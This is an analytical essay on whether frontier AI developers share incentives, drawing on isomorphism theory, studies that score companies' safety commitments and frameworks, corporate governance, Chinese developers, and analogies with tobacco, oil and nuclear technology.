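In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a reason to expect organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or publishers, to resemble each other closely, even without looking inside each one. A field includes the organisations that provide similar products, along with their suppliers, customers and regulators. DiMaggio and Powell called the process of growing alike institutional isomorphism, and argued that it can happen even when the shared practices don't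 make the organisations more efficient. They cite the sociologist John Meyer's claim that one can easily predict how a newly emerging nation will organise its administration without knowing anything about the nation itself.

They distinguished three channels, all of which have left some trace among AI developers.

Coercion comes from the law and from organisations that others depend on. California's Senate Bill 53 is the clearest example because it makes safety frameworks compulsory. The Seoul commitments applied milder pressure, and several signatories had published no framework by December 2025. Customer pressure doesn't always produce uniformity either, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI made a deal.

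Organisations are most likely to imitate one that seems successful or legitimate when they are unsure what works. Nobody knows how to measure the risks of a frontier model well, so developers have good reason to copy each other. Williams and Freund observe that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, which is direct evidence of imitation. It is less clear that the later weakening of pause commitments spread in the same way. If it did, the imitators should have changed their policies after Anthropic and borrowed some of its wording, and some of them should have been companies without close rivals. Outsiders can check all of this in dated public documents.

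**Shared professions** make organisations alike because their staff have the same training and move between employers. Vaughan used this idea to explain why NASA's managers and engineers agreed so often. A manager told her that they thought alike because they had all trained as engineers. Moves between AI developers are easy to document. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, and Karnofsky had worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. But there is much less evidence that these people agree on how much testing is enough. Staff may also move because they disagree with their employer, as several of Anthropic's founders did, and then build something different.

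If isomorphism is strong, an analyst can predict some features of an unobserved developer from its field. A new company covered by Senate Bill 53 will probably publish a framework with capability thresholds, because the law requires a framework and the company can use existing ones as a template. The prediction is weaker for a state laboratory that hires few people from the existing companies and answers to none of the same regulators.

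Isomorphism also makes the known cases less informative. Developers that copied the same policy are not independent observations, so finding the same clause at five of them may reveal little more than finding it at one. Similar conduct also does not show that developers have similar incentives, because a company may copy a rule that suits its rival's situation better than its own. Researchers have to measure how much developers still differ.

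Organisations may become more alike on paper while still working differently in practice. In 1977 Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the structures outsiders expect but keep their daily work separate from them. A developer could copy Anthropic's framework word for word and still employ people who interpret a worrying test result quite differently. NASA had a formal review to challenge its engineers' judgements of risk, and the O-rings passed that review before every flight.

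## Whether AI developers share the same incentives

A law or an influential template can make developers' documents look alike, so finding out how much the developers differ requires a systematic comparison. Two groups of researchers have scored many companies against a single list of criteria. Both used published documents, so their scores measure what companies disclose and promise. Connecting those scores to what the companies stand to gain or lose requires a further argument.

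### Sixteen companies with the same promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard against theft of the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

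Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.3 per cent.

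The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the commitments suited the first companies' business practices better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other companies.

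These two comparisons overlap almost entirely, because the first signatories were the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to matter much by itself. But Inflection is one company, and it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in the year the scoring ended.

Some of the commitments, such as the promise to protect model weights, made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Commitments that didn't apply to a company could also raise its score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either.

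The scoring was also uncertain. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6 per cent before the team discussed the rest. If they had awarded the same share of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 and 22.9 per cent. Giving one company, Palantir, either no points or full marks would produce that difference.

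### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

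Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The same company can look conscientious or negligent depending on the standard, but the companies' ranking hardly changes. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The differences between companies therefore probably aren't just scoring errors. But companies score higher in both studies for documenting what they do, so the agreement doesn't show that the highest-scoring companies are the most careful.

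Scores in the second study depend heavily on wording, so "we may consider" gets a lower score than "we will". A company therefore scores well for a precise framework even if it ignores it, and badly for a vague one even if its internal practices are good. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

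### From scores to incentives

Companies with the same score can have different incentives. Suppose that publishing a detailed promise brings one company a benefit of 6 and a legal risk of 3, and brings another a benefit of 3 and a legal risk of 2. Both publish and get the same score. If a new law adds 2 to the legal risk, the first company still gains by publishing, but the second doesn't.

Stelling and colleagues found that a company outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models can make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

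Comparing different indicators for the same companies is more informative. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. General secrecy can't explain this difference. Wang and colleagues think market forces reward companies for reporting capabilities, which is plausible because these reports also advertise their models. Some of the other eleven may have had no evaluations to report, so the figures don't show that all of them were hiding bad results.

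The frameworks also contain evidence about rivalry. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much a model would add to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Even before Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor's were weaker. The three companies have different owners and funding, so concern about rivals doesn't seem to require dependence on outside investors. They may also have copied the idea from one another, since the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision.

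### Who pays and who decides

Fan and Nguyen (2025) compared the corporate forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The table adds the ownership of Google DeepMind and Meta to their account, all as of spring 2025.

| Developer | Source of money | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors, including Google and Amazon | A board, with a trust due to appoint most of its members |
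| OpenAI | Outside investors, chiefly Microsoft | The board of a non-profit |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Meta | Its own business, mainly advertising | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Outside investors, some of whom also back Elon Musk's other companies | Musk, its only director |

A start-up has to keep persuading investors that its value is rising. xAI, for example, raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $5 billion that November. If a delay made a start-up look weak just before a funding round, the start-up might have to accept worse terms or buy less computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division can rely on profits from their parent companies' other products, but those companies also have more to lose, because an accident with a model could drive away advertisers on unrelated products.

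A developer's legal form affects what its directors may do more than what they gain by doing it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. But people harmed by an unsafe model can't sue the directors for getting that balance wrong, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Musk also founded xAI as a benefit corporation, under Nevada law, with no independent body to check him.

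Anthropic's trust is a stronger safeguard because its members have no financial stake in the company. It can protect directors from ordinary investor pressure, but it may not withstand nearly all the investors acting together, because a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Releasing a model's weights changes how a developer earns money. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer must profit in some other way, perhaps by selling a hosted version or attracting customers to other services. The developer also can't recall the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Society therefore has good reason to want longer tests before release, but the developer has a reason to test longer only if it would bear some of the harm.

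Pressure from government customers depends on how much a developer sells to them. A developer that sold little to governments would have had less to lose than Anthropic by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Liability is more uniform where the same law applies. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The fine also gives companies a reason to publish a framework that promises little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which all five leading American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

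### Does "amoral drift" reach the other developers?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder plans to make a company more profitable and more harmful, and offers its shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Managers who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before any bidder appears.

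OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. They want profit as much as shareholders do, and can do far more damage by leaving.

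The main evidence is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its non-profit board dismissed him. The board had no shareholders to satisfy, but Microsoft supplied the company's computing power. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. Many staff owned shares that were about to become much more valuable. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

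In their letter, the employees gave a different reason, accusing the board of incompetence and of undermining the company's mission. They may have believed this, wanted to protect their shares, or both. Comparing signing rates between employees who had valuable shares and those who had few could help separate these motives, but about 96 per cent of the staff signed, leaving hardly any non-signers to compare. The chapter concedes that it can "only speculate" about what happened.

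The chapter discusses Anthropic mainly to predict that it would drift. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its pledge may look like that drift, but Karnofsky argued for the revision from inside the company, and there is no public sign that staff or suppliers forced the board to act. The mechanism may therefore not explain the most prominent change even at one of the two companies the chapter's theory was developed for.

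The argument is weaker for Google DeepMind. Its researchers are scarce and could leave, as OpenAI's threatened to do. But Alphabet provides most of the computing power itself, so no outside supplier has Microsoft's leverage. Alphabet's employees also gain proportionally less from any one model. If a successful release added $50 billion to a company's value, an employee's shares would rise by about 63 per cent at a company worth $80 billion, but by only 2.5 per cent at one worth $2 trillion.

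Alphabet and Meta fit Hart and Zingales's original theory better in one respect, because both are public companies. But their founders hold most of the votes, which prevents a hostile takeover and is one of the protections that Hart and Zingales recommend. Share prices can still put pressure on managers. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, Samsung lost more than $120 billion in value because investors feared that it was falling behind in AI. Such pressure gives managers a reason to keep competing in AI even if their company never had a social mission to drift from, and Meta never claimed to put safety ahead of profit in the way that OpenAI did.

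At xAI, investors and employees expect large profits, but there was no independent board for them to defeat. Musk could also draw on his other businesses, and had already diverted Nvidia chips from Tesla to X and xAI, so his incentives depend on the whole group of companies. xAI weakened its framework between February and August 2025, replacing a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them information. That resembles drift, but it's unclear from the wording whether investors, lawyers or Musk wanted the change.

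A narrower claim applies to more developers. People who control something a developer can't replace can penalize it for being cautious if they want speed. An analyst can check whether any developer depends on such people. In China they might include government officials, foreign customers and the companies that provide access to advanced chips.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers' incentives are the hardest to infer from studies of OpenAI and Anthropic, because their funding, laws and politics all differ from those of the two American companies. Few outside researchers can check how Chinese developers make decisions, which also makes the extrapolator's circle (having to know about the target already to justify extrapolating to it) especially hard to escape. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that research on safety frameworks and research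 on Chinese AI governance have developed largely separately.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with Chinese developers and people close to regulators. Most of them are unnamed, and they had reasons to make certain claims. For example, several argued that American chip restrictions leave less computing power for safety tests, and many Chinese companies want those restrictions lifted.

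#### Funding

Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so Chinese developers increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. They therefore compete with American developers for some of the same customers and could lose them by releasing a model late. This pressure to release models quickly is the clearest incentive the two groups share.

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, is harder to compare with an American start-up. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that assumes the state will support it. It may therefore worry more about disappointing officials than about losing customers. Other developers have resisted central and local governments' attempts to acquire shares, because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

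A local government that does own shares may also want different things from an ordinary investor. Superiors judge local leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An AI release that threatened public order could hurt an official's career even if it made money.

When chips are scarce, safety testing also takes up a larger share of a developer's computing power. If a thorough safety evaluation needs 1,000 units of computing power, it uses 1 per cent of the supply of a developer with 100,000 units, but 10 per cent for a developer with 10,000. Two developers that cared equally about safety could therefore do very different amounts of testing.

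#### Regulation and state expectations

Chinese developers must follow rules about what their models say, and regulators are mainly concerned with information security and political content. The state also regulates some uses in detail. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that new rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14.

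Chinese developers face less pressure over catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article on AI that China added to its cybersecurity law creates no new binding duties for developers. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of human control over AI as a medium-to-low priority. Graylin found that developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they have little reason to do more than the rules require.

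American federal policy doesn't contrast sharply on this point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the federal evaluation process begun by an executive order in June 2026 as voluntary and incomplete. Binding duties, such as California's, come from outside that process and may not cover a given Chinese developer.

The Chinese state could also change developers' incentives quickly. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that officials were considering restrictions on exporting the most capable models. The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing weights. He suggests that the labs may not have known about the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than reported. Broad restrictions would cut developers off from the foreign customers who give them a reason to keep up with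 American rivals.

#### Published safety commitments

In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the commitments very similar to international ones. But DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments lacked a framework in December 2025, compared with three of the other seventeen. If the six companies without one had been chosen at random from the twenty, the probability of including all three Chinese companies would be about 1.8 per cent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nationality may not explain the pattern either, because the three non-Chinese companies without a framework were also outside the leading group. A developer's size or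 position may matter more than its country.

A similar gap appears among agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a safety framework for one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, compared with half of all thirty agents in the index. It warns that the Chinese companies may have safety practices they don't document publicly. A company that reports privately to a regulator would look the same in such a study as one that does nothing.

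The Chinese system does not prevent organisations from publishing frameworks when they have reason to. Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, released one in 2025 with the results of its risk evaluations. Its example is weaker evidence of what a private developer would do, which may gain nothing from publishing a document that neither its customers nor its regulators request.

### Mirror-imaging and the opposite mistake

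Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for the error of assuming that others will reason as one's own side would. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, discussed it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A well-known example is the American failure to anticipate India's nuclear tests in May 1998. India's new governing party had promised to make the country a nuclear power, but American officials saw how much India would lose from sanctions and expected it to hold back. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed the assumption that Indian leaders would behave as Americans would.

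American officials misjudged how Indian leaders valued the consequences, and analysts could easily misjudge AI developers in the same way. An analyst in San Francisco who constantly hears about a race to AGI may assume that a Chinese developer is releasing models quickly to get there first. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A lab that wants overseas customers may release models just as quickly as one that wants to reach AGI first, but it would respond differently to an agreement that limited only the most advanced research.

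Wrongly assuming that a rival shares one's own incentives can make a race worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers keep going if they think a rival is too likely never to stop. An American developer that wrongly assumed a Chinese rival was as determined as itself might refuse a pause that both would have accepted. Chinese developers could make the same mistake about American ones. People can also make it within a country, for instance by assuming that executives at Meta worry about the same dangers as those at Anthropic.

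Developers in different countries can share incentives, so it would be a mistake to dismiss evidence about commercial pressure by assuming that Chinese companies simply do what the state tells them. The heads of Chinese labs gave Graylin commercial reasons for releasing weights, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. They might have concealed political pressure from an American visitor, but the labs' dependence on overseas revenue makes the commercial explanation credible.

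Chinese policy researchers also follow foreign work on AI governance closely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in early 2025 one of China's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum about unrestrained competition in AI. A speech abroad is weak evidence of what the government will do at home, but it shows that the idea of a dangerous race is familiar to China's leadership.

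Mirror-imaging and assuming total difference both make the mistake of replacing an estimate with an assumption. Suppose that 65 per cent of developers weaken a pledge where the mechanism found in American companies operates, and 30 per cent weaken one where it doesn't. Mirror-imaging leads an analyst to predict a 65 per cent chance that a Chinese developer will weaken a pledge, while assuming total difference leads to a prediction of 30 per cent. An analyst who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the mechanism operates should predict 44 per cent (0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 30). The 40 per cent is hard to estimate, but evidence about the developer's customers, owners and regulators can improve the estimate.

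### Which incentives are common

Nearly all commercial developers appear to have an incentive to build capable models and advertise them. Every company in the White House study reported capabilities, and Chinese developers that sell abroad need foreign customers to notice their models' capabilities. Frontier developers also seem widely concerned about falling behind, since companies with quite different owners express this concern in their frameworks. It is reasonable to attribute these two incentives to an unobserved commercial developer with close rivals, though not automatically to a state laboratory.

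Developers differ much more in how much they lose by being cautious. A delay may threaten a start-up's next funding round but reduce Alphabet's profits only slightly. How much xAI loses depends heavily on what Musk wants from his group of companies, and how much DeepSeek loses may depend on officials. Developers under the same law face the same legal penalties, but penalties differ between jurisdictions. So even if two developers both want to stay competitive, we can't infer that they would give up the same amount of testing to do so.

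Comparing how developers respond to the same event would help show how much these differences matter. When one company releases a much better model, researchers could check whether its rivals shorten their tests, using records of when each test began and ended. If start-ups shortened their tests but Google DeepMind and Meta didn't, the source of funding probably matters. If all of them did, rivalry seems to matter regardless of who provides the money. Five developers are too few for a precise estimate, but studying several releases would provide more than one comparison for each developer.

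Resolving other uncertainties requires evidence from inside the companies. For Google DeepMind, it would help to know whether Alphabet's product divisions can set a release date over the objections of safety staff. For amoral drift, records of what employees stood to gain when they pressured a board would be useful. The terms of the state's shareholding in DeepSeek would show whether officials can appoint directors or block a release. If Beijing does restrict exports of advanced models, researchers could also see whether developers that lose foreign customers slow their releases or keep the same pace because the state wants them to.

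## Whether other industries are a guide to AI developers

Records from inside AI companies are scarce, so people who write about the companies' incentives often use evidence from industries whose records have come out in lawsuits. Tobacco and oil are common choices. Companies in both industries studied the dangers of their products and told the public something different. If AI developers are in a similar position, an analyst might expect similar conduct from a developer that nobody has studied.

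*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues at length from the history of other industries. It uses historical cases, simulations and tests of AI models to derive principles for legislators who may have to act before much harm has occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and California's government received the report in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

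### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Their three main cases are internet security, consumer products (mostly tobacco) and energy (mostly oil). In each, they looked for critical junctures, meaning moments when regulation could have changed an important outcome. They read newspapers, journal articles and government documents from those moments, along with later scholarship.

Cigarette makers had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful. By the mid-1950s outside scientists had linked it to lung cancer too, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also supported research organisations that called for more studies. One executive stated that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning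 on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for that line and opposed a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, commissioned a 1968 study that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63–83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

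In the internet case, nobody concealed the weaknesses of computer networks. Researchers had described them openly for years before 1988, when a graduate student released a program that spread to 5–10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted because engineers had built later systems on the early designs.

Even in the other two cases, people outside the companies also knew. Outside scientists published the link between smoking and cancer, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. The companies could still make published evidence look weaker than it was. It is also unclear how firm the oil companies' knowledge was, because Bommasani and colleagues call the consequences they documented "speculative" in one passage and their evidence "conclusive" in another. A company may honestly be unsure when it plays down a speculative forecast, but it is lying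 if it contradicts conclusive evidence. Much of what AI developers know about catastrophic risk is closer to speculative. For example, two honest readers of Anthropic's ambiguous laboratory trial could describe the same model differently.

### From concealment to outside verification

The argument from these cases to AI is that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but may not share everything they know because they have to earn a return. Without that knowledge, governments act late. Tobacco shows that companies can mislead people even when evidence is public, so disclosure isn't enough, and outsiders must be able to check what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify".

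They want developers to disclose more about how they obtain training data, how they protect and test their models, and how people use the models after release. To show the need, they cite the 2024 transparency index, on which developers averaged 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for reducing risks and 15 per cent for effects after release. Rishi Bommasani helped create that index, so the index isn't independent support for his recommendations, though anyone can check the scores against the companies' publications.

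Outside testers would need legal protection, because many companies' terms of service forbid research into their models' flaws. Employees would need it too, because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and in 2025 a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's Senate Bill 53 has since closed that gap for large developers.

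After drawing these lessons, the authors add that they do not mean to suggest that AI development "follows the same trajectory or incentives as past industries", or that AI companies share the motives of the companies in their cases. But they do attribute some incentives to developers, since they mention the need for a return on investment and the possibility that competition discourages openness. They are therefore best read as denying that the incentives are the same, while allowing that they may overlap.

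Whether the recommendations survive the disclaimer depends on what each of them assumes about a developer.

| Recommendation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Publish findings about risk | The developer knows things that outsiders don't, and won't publish all of them unprompted |
| Let outsiders test models | The developer may overlook a danger or understate it |
| Protect whistleblowers | Staff may know of a danger, and the developer may punish them for reporting it |
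| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Harm may follow a pattern that no single company would notice |

None of the assumptions in the table requires a developer to resemble a tobacco company. The strongest is that a company may hold private knowledge of a risk and gain from concealing it, and some of the recommendations don't depend even on that. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand such a new technology, which is a reason to let outsiders test a company's models even if the company is honest.

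A rule can be worthwhile even when concealment is unlikely. Suppose that inspecting a model costs $2 million and that discovering a concealed danger prevents $200 million of harm. If the inspection always finds such a danger, it pays for itself whenever the probability of one is above 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, a legislator should order the inspection, but an analyst asked about that developer should say that it probably isn't hiding anything. The tobacco case can therefore provide much weaker evidence and still justify the policy than it would need to provide to support a forecast of concealment. There must still be some reason to put the probability above 1 per cent, since otherwise the same reasoning would justify inspecting every business in the state. Harsher measures, such as treating a developer's silence as an admission, would require a much higher probability.

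### Whether AI companies are more open

One objection to the comparison is that AI companies volunteer information that tobacco companies hid. Bommasani and colleagues accept that many American AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They answer that only time will show whether real accountability follows.

Their survey of AI risks gives the objection some support, because it includes developers' reports of risks from their own models, and nothing in the account of the tobacco industry is comparable. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its models' risk as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Google reported that a model had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

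But an AI developer can gain from some of these disclosures. Evidence that a model could help an expert hacker also shows that the model is powerful, which may attract customers and investors, whereas evidence that cigarettes cause cancer did not make them more attractive. A better test of openness is whether a developer publishes evidence that its safeguards failed. The companies that made commitments to the White House reported capabilities much more often than safety evaluations. Voluntary disclosure can also decline, as transparency scores did in 2025.

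In one respect, the tobacco comparison may make AI look safer than it is. Outside scientists studied smokers without the companies' help, but they can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A developer could therefore be the only one to know about a danger for as long as it kept the model to itself.

### Notorious cases and quiet ones

The tobacco and oil cases are famous because companies deceived the public and were sued for it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe tobacco as "particularly egregious". If a manufacturer had found a danger in its product and quietly withdrawn it, there would have been no trial, and historians would probably not have written about it. Cases chosen for their outcome can show that some companies conceal damaging knowledge, but not how often companies with such knowledge do so.

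Searching for critical junctures adds another bias. If a juncture is a moment when regulation could have helped, researchers will leave out moments when a rule would have achieved nothing, or when officials feared a danger that turned out to be imaginary. This way of selecting cases therefore favours early action.

Three short cases of successful regulation make the selection of cases less one-sided. American regulators assess pesticides through toxicity studies and review them as knowledge improves, but they also grant conditional approvals and emergency exemptions so that farmers can protect their crops. California's building code limits the height of each stair to 7.5 inches, and builders routinely build houses under it. One official estimate is that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades.

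With these cases included, the evidence looks like this:

| | Good outcome | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rules | Pesticides, building codes, seat belts | No case |
| Late or weak rules | No case | Tobacco, oil, internet security |

The pattern in the table has no exceptions because two kinds of case are missing. NASA's launch reviews before the *Challenger* disaster would belong in the top right if they counted as rules. An industry that stayed safe without regulation would belong in the bottom left. Without such cases, the table can't show how much difference rules make.

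The successful cases are mainly evidence against the fear that regulation would ruin AI companies, and offer little evidence about what companies hide. The history of seat belts is relevant to companies' incentives, but it complicates the argument because car manufacturers behaved differently from one another. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, nine years before the American government required belts in new cars over the car industry's opposition. An analyst who knew only that the industry opposed the requirement might have wrongly predicted that no manufacturer would offer the belts voluntarily. AI developers could differ in similar ways, which would make the industry as a whole a poor guide to any one of them.

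Bommasani and colleagues themselves list some differences between these industries and AI. A government can enforce rules about pesticides, buildings and seat belts within its borders more easily than rules about software. A seat belt protects the person who wears it, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. They also say that building codes came from long trial and error, which is tolerable when a mistake damages one building but may not be when it affects a whole country.

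### Forty-three uses of the nuclear analogy

AI is also often compared to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this comparison. They cover controlling a new technology in its early years, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The comparison can therefore be with a wartime bomb project, a treaty or a regulated power station. Of these, the power station's operator is most like a commercial AI developer, while the bomb project is more like a secret state laboratory.

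Critics say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the analogy to help. Hatz replies that people use it in three ways that don't require close similarity. The first is to borrow concepts, as in one study in her review that combined theories of arms races and patent races. It found that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

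People also use nuclear history as a warning. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept rules that protect the leader's advantage. The plan can also expand people's sense of what is possible, because governments seriously discussed giving up control of the world's most powerful weapon.

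These uses are defensible, but the criticisms do apply to copying nuclear institutions. Many authors have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Software is much harder to track than uranium, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Most of the analyses Hatz reviewed also stress the agency's limits as a model. Some researchers would control AI chips instead, since chips are physical objects with few suppliers. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material, and controlling them does nothing about a trained model that someone has already released.

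Hatz argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. That is true, but much of what the analyst learns comes from knowledge of AI. This is a version of the extrapolator's circle, because an analyst has to know that software is hard to inspect before concluding that inspections would fail, and could have reached that conclusion without studying nuclear inspections.

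Her review is a better guide to how people use the analogy than to how often it is right. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so a researcher who examined the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend would not appear. She also reports that all 43 works are limited because the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can observe how it would have gone under other policies. For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and inferred that rival AI teams would also stay close behind a secretive leader. His example is a reason to investigate that possibility, but a single project can't show how often secrecy fails.

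### A test on 57 cases

Testing whether historical comparisons help people understand new cases is a more direct way to judge them. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI systems that predict the effects of policies. Its appendices describe an earlier system that the researchers used to test whether past governance failures help to classify recent ones.

The paper collects 57 cases, 30 of them historical, from 14 fields including aviation, finance and public health, and assigns each to one of seven types of failure. "Capability leakage", for example, covers both the black market through which A.Q. Khan's network spread nuclear technology and the theft of AI trade secrets by a former Google employee.

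Without any examples, a language model chose the same type of failure as Le and colleagues in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for always choosing the most common type. When the model received historical examples from outside AI, its accuracy on a held-out set rose from 75 to 83 per cent. Le and colleagues call this direct evidence that the same types of failure recur, but they don't report how many cases the comparison used. If it used twelve, as another of their experiments did, the model got one more case right with the examples.

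Other results depend on the scoring. When a language model used older cases to classify cases from 2023 to 2026, its first choice was right 45 per cent of the time, but it scored 86 per cent under the most generous scoring.

The labels are a bigger weakness, because the authors supplied them. The authors describe every row as hand-authored, but according to a note to one of their tables, a Claude model coded the causal chains. If one language model helped write the answers and another then gave the same answers, the match may reflect tendencies that the models share.

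As a partial check, Le and colleagues compared their own judgement of which safeguard had failed with the finding of an official inquiry in eight of the cases, and matched it in four. On Fukushima, the inquiry blamed weak enforcement, while they had recorded a lack of resilience. A language model given only neutral facts matched the inquiries in five of the same eight cases, one more than they did. It also matched them in three scandals that Le and colleagues hadn't coded, which brought its total to 8 of 11.

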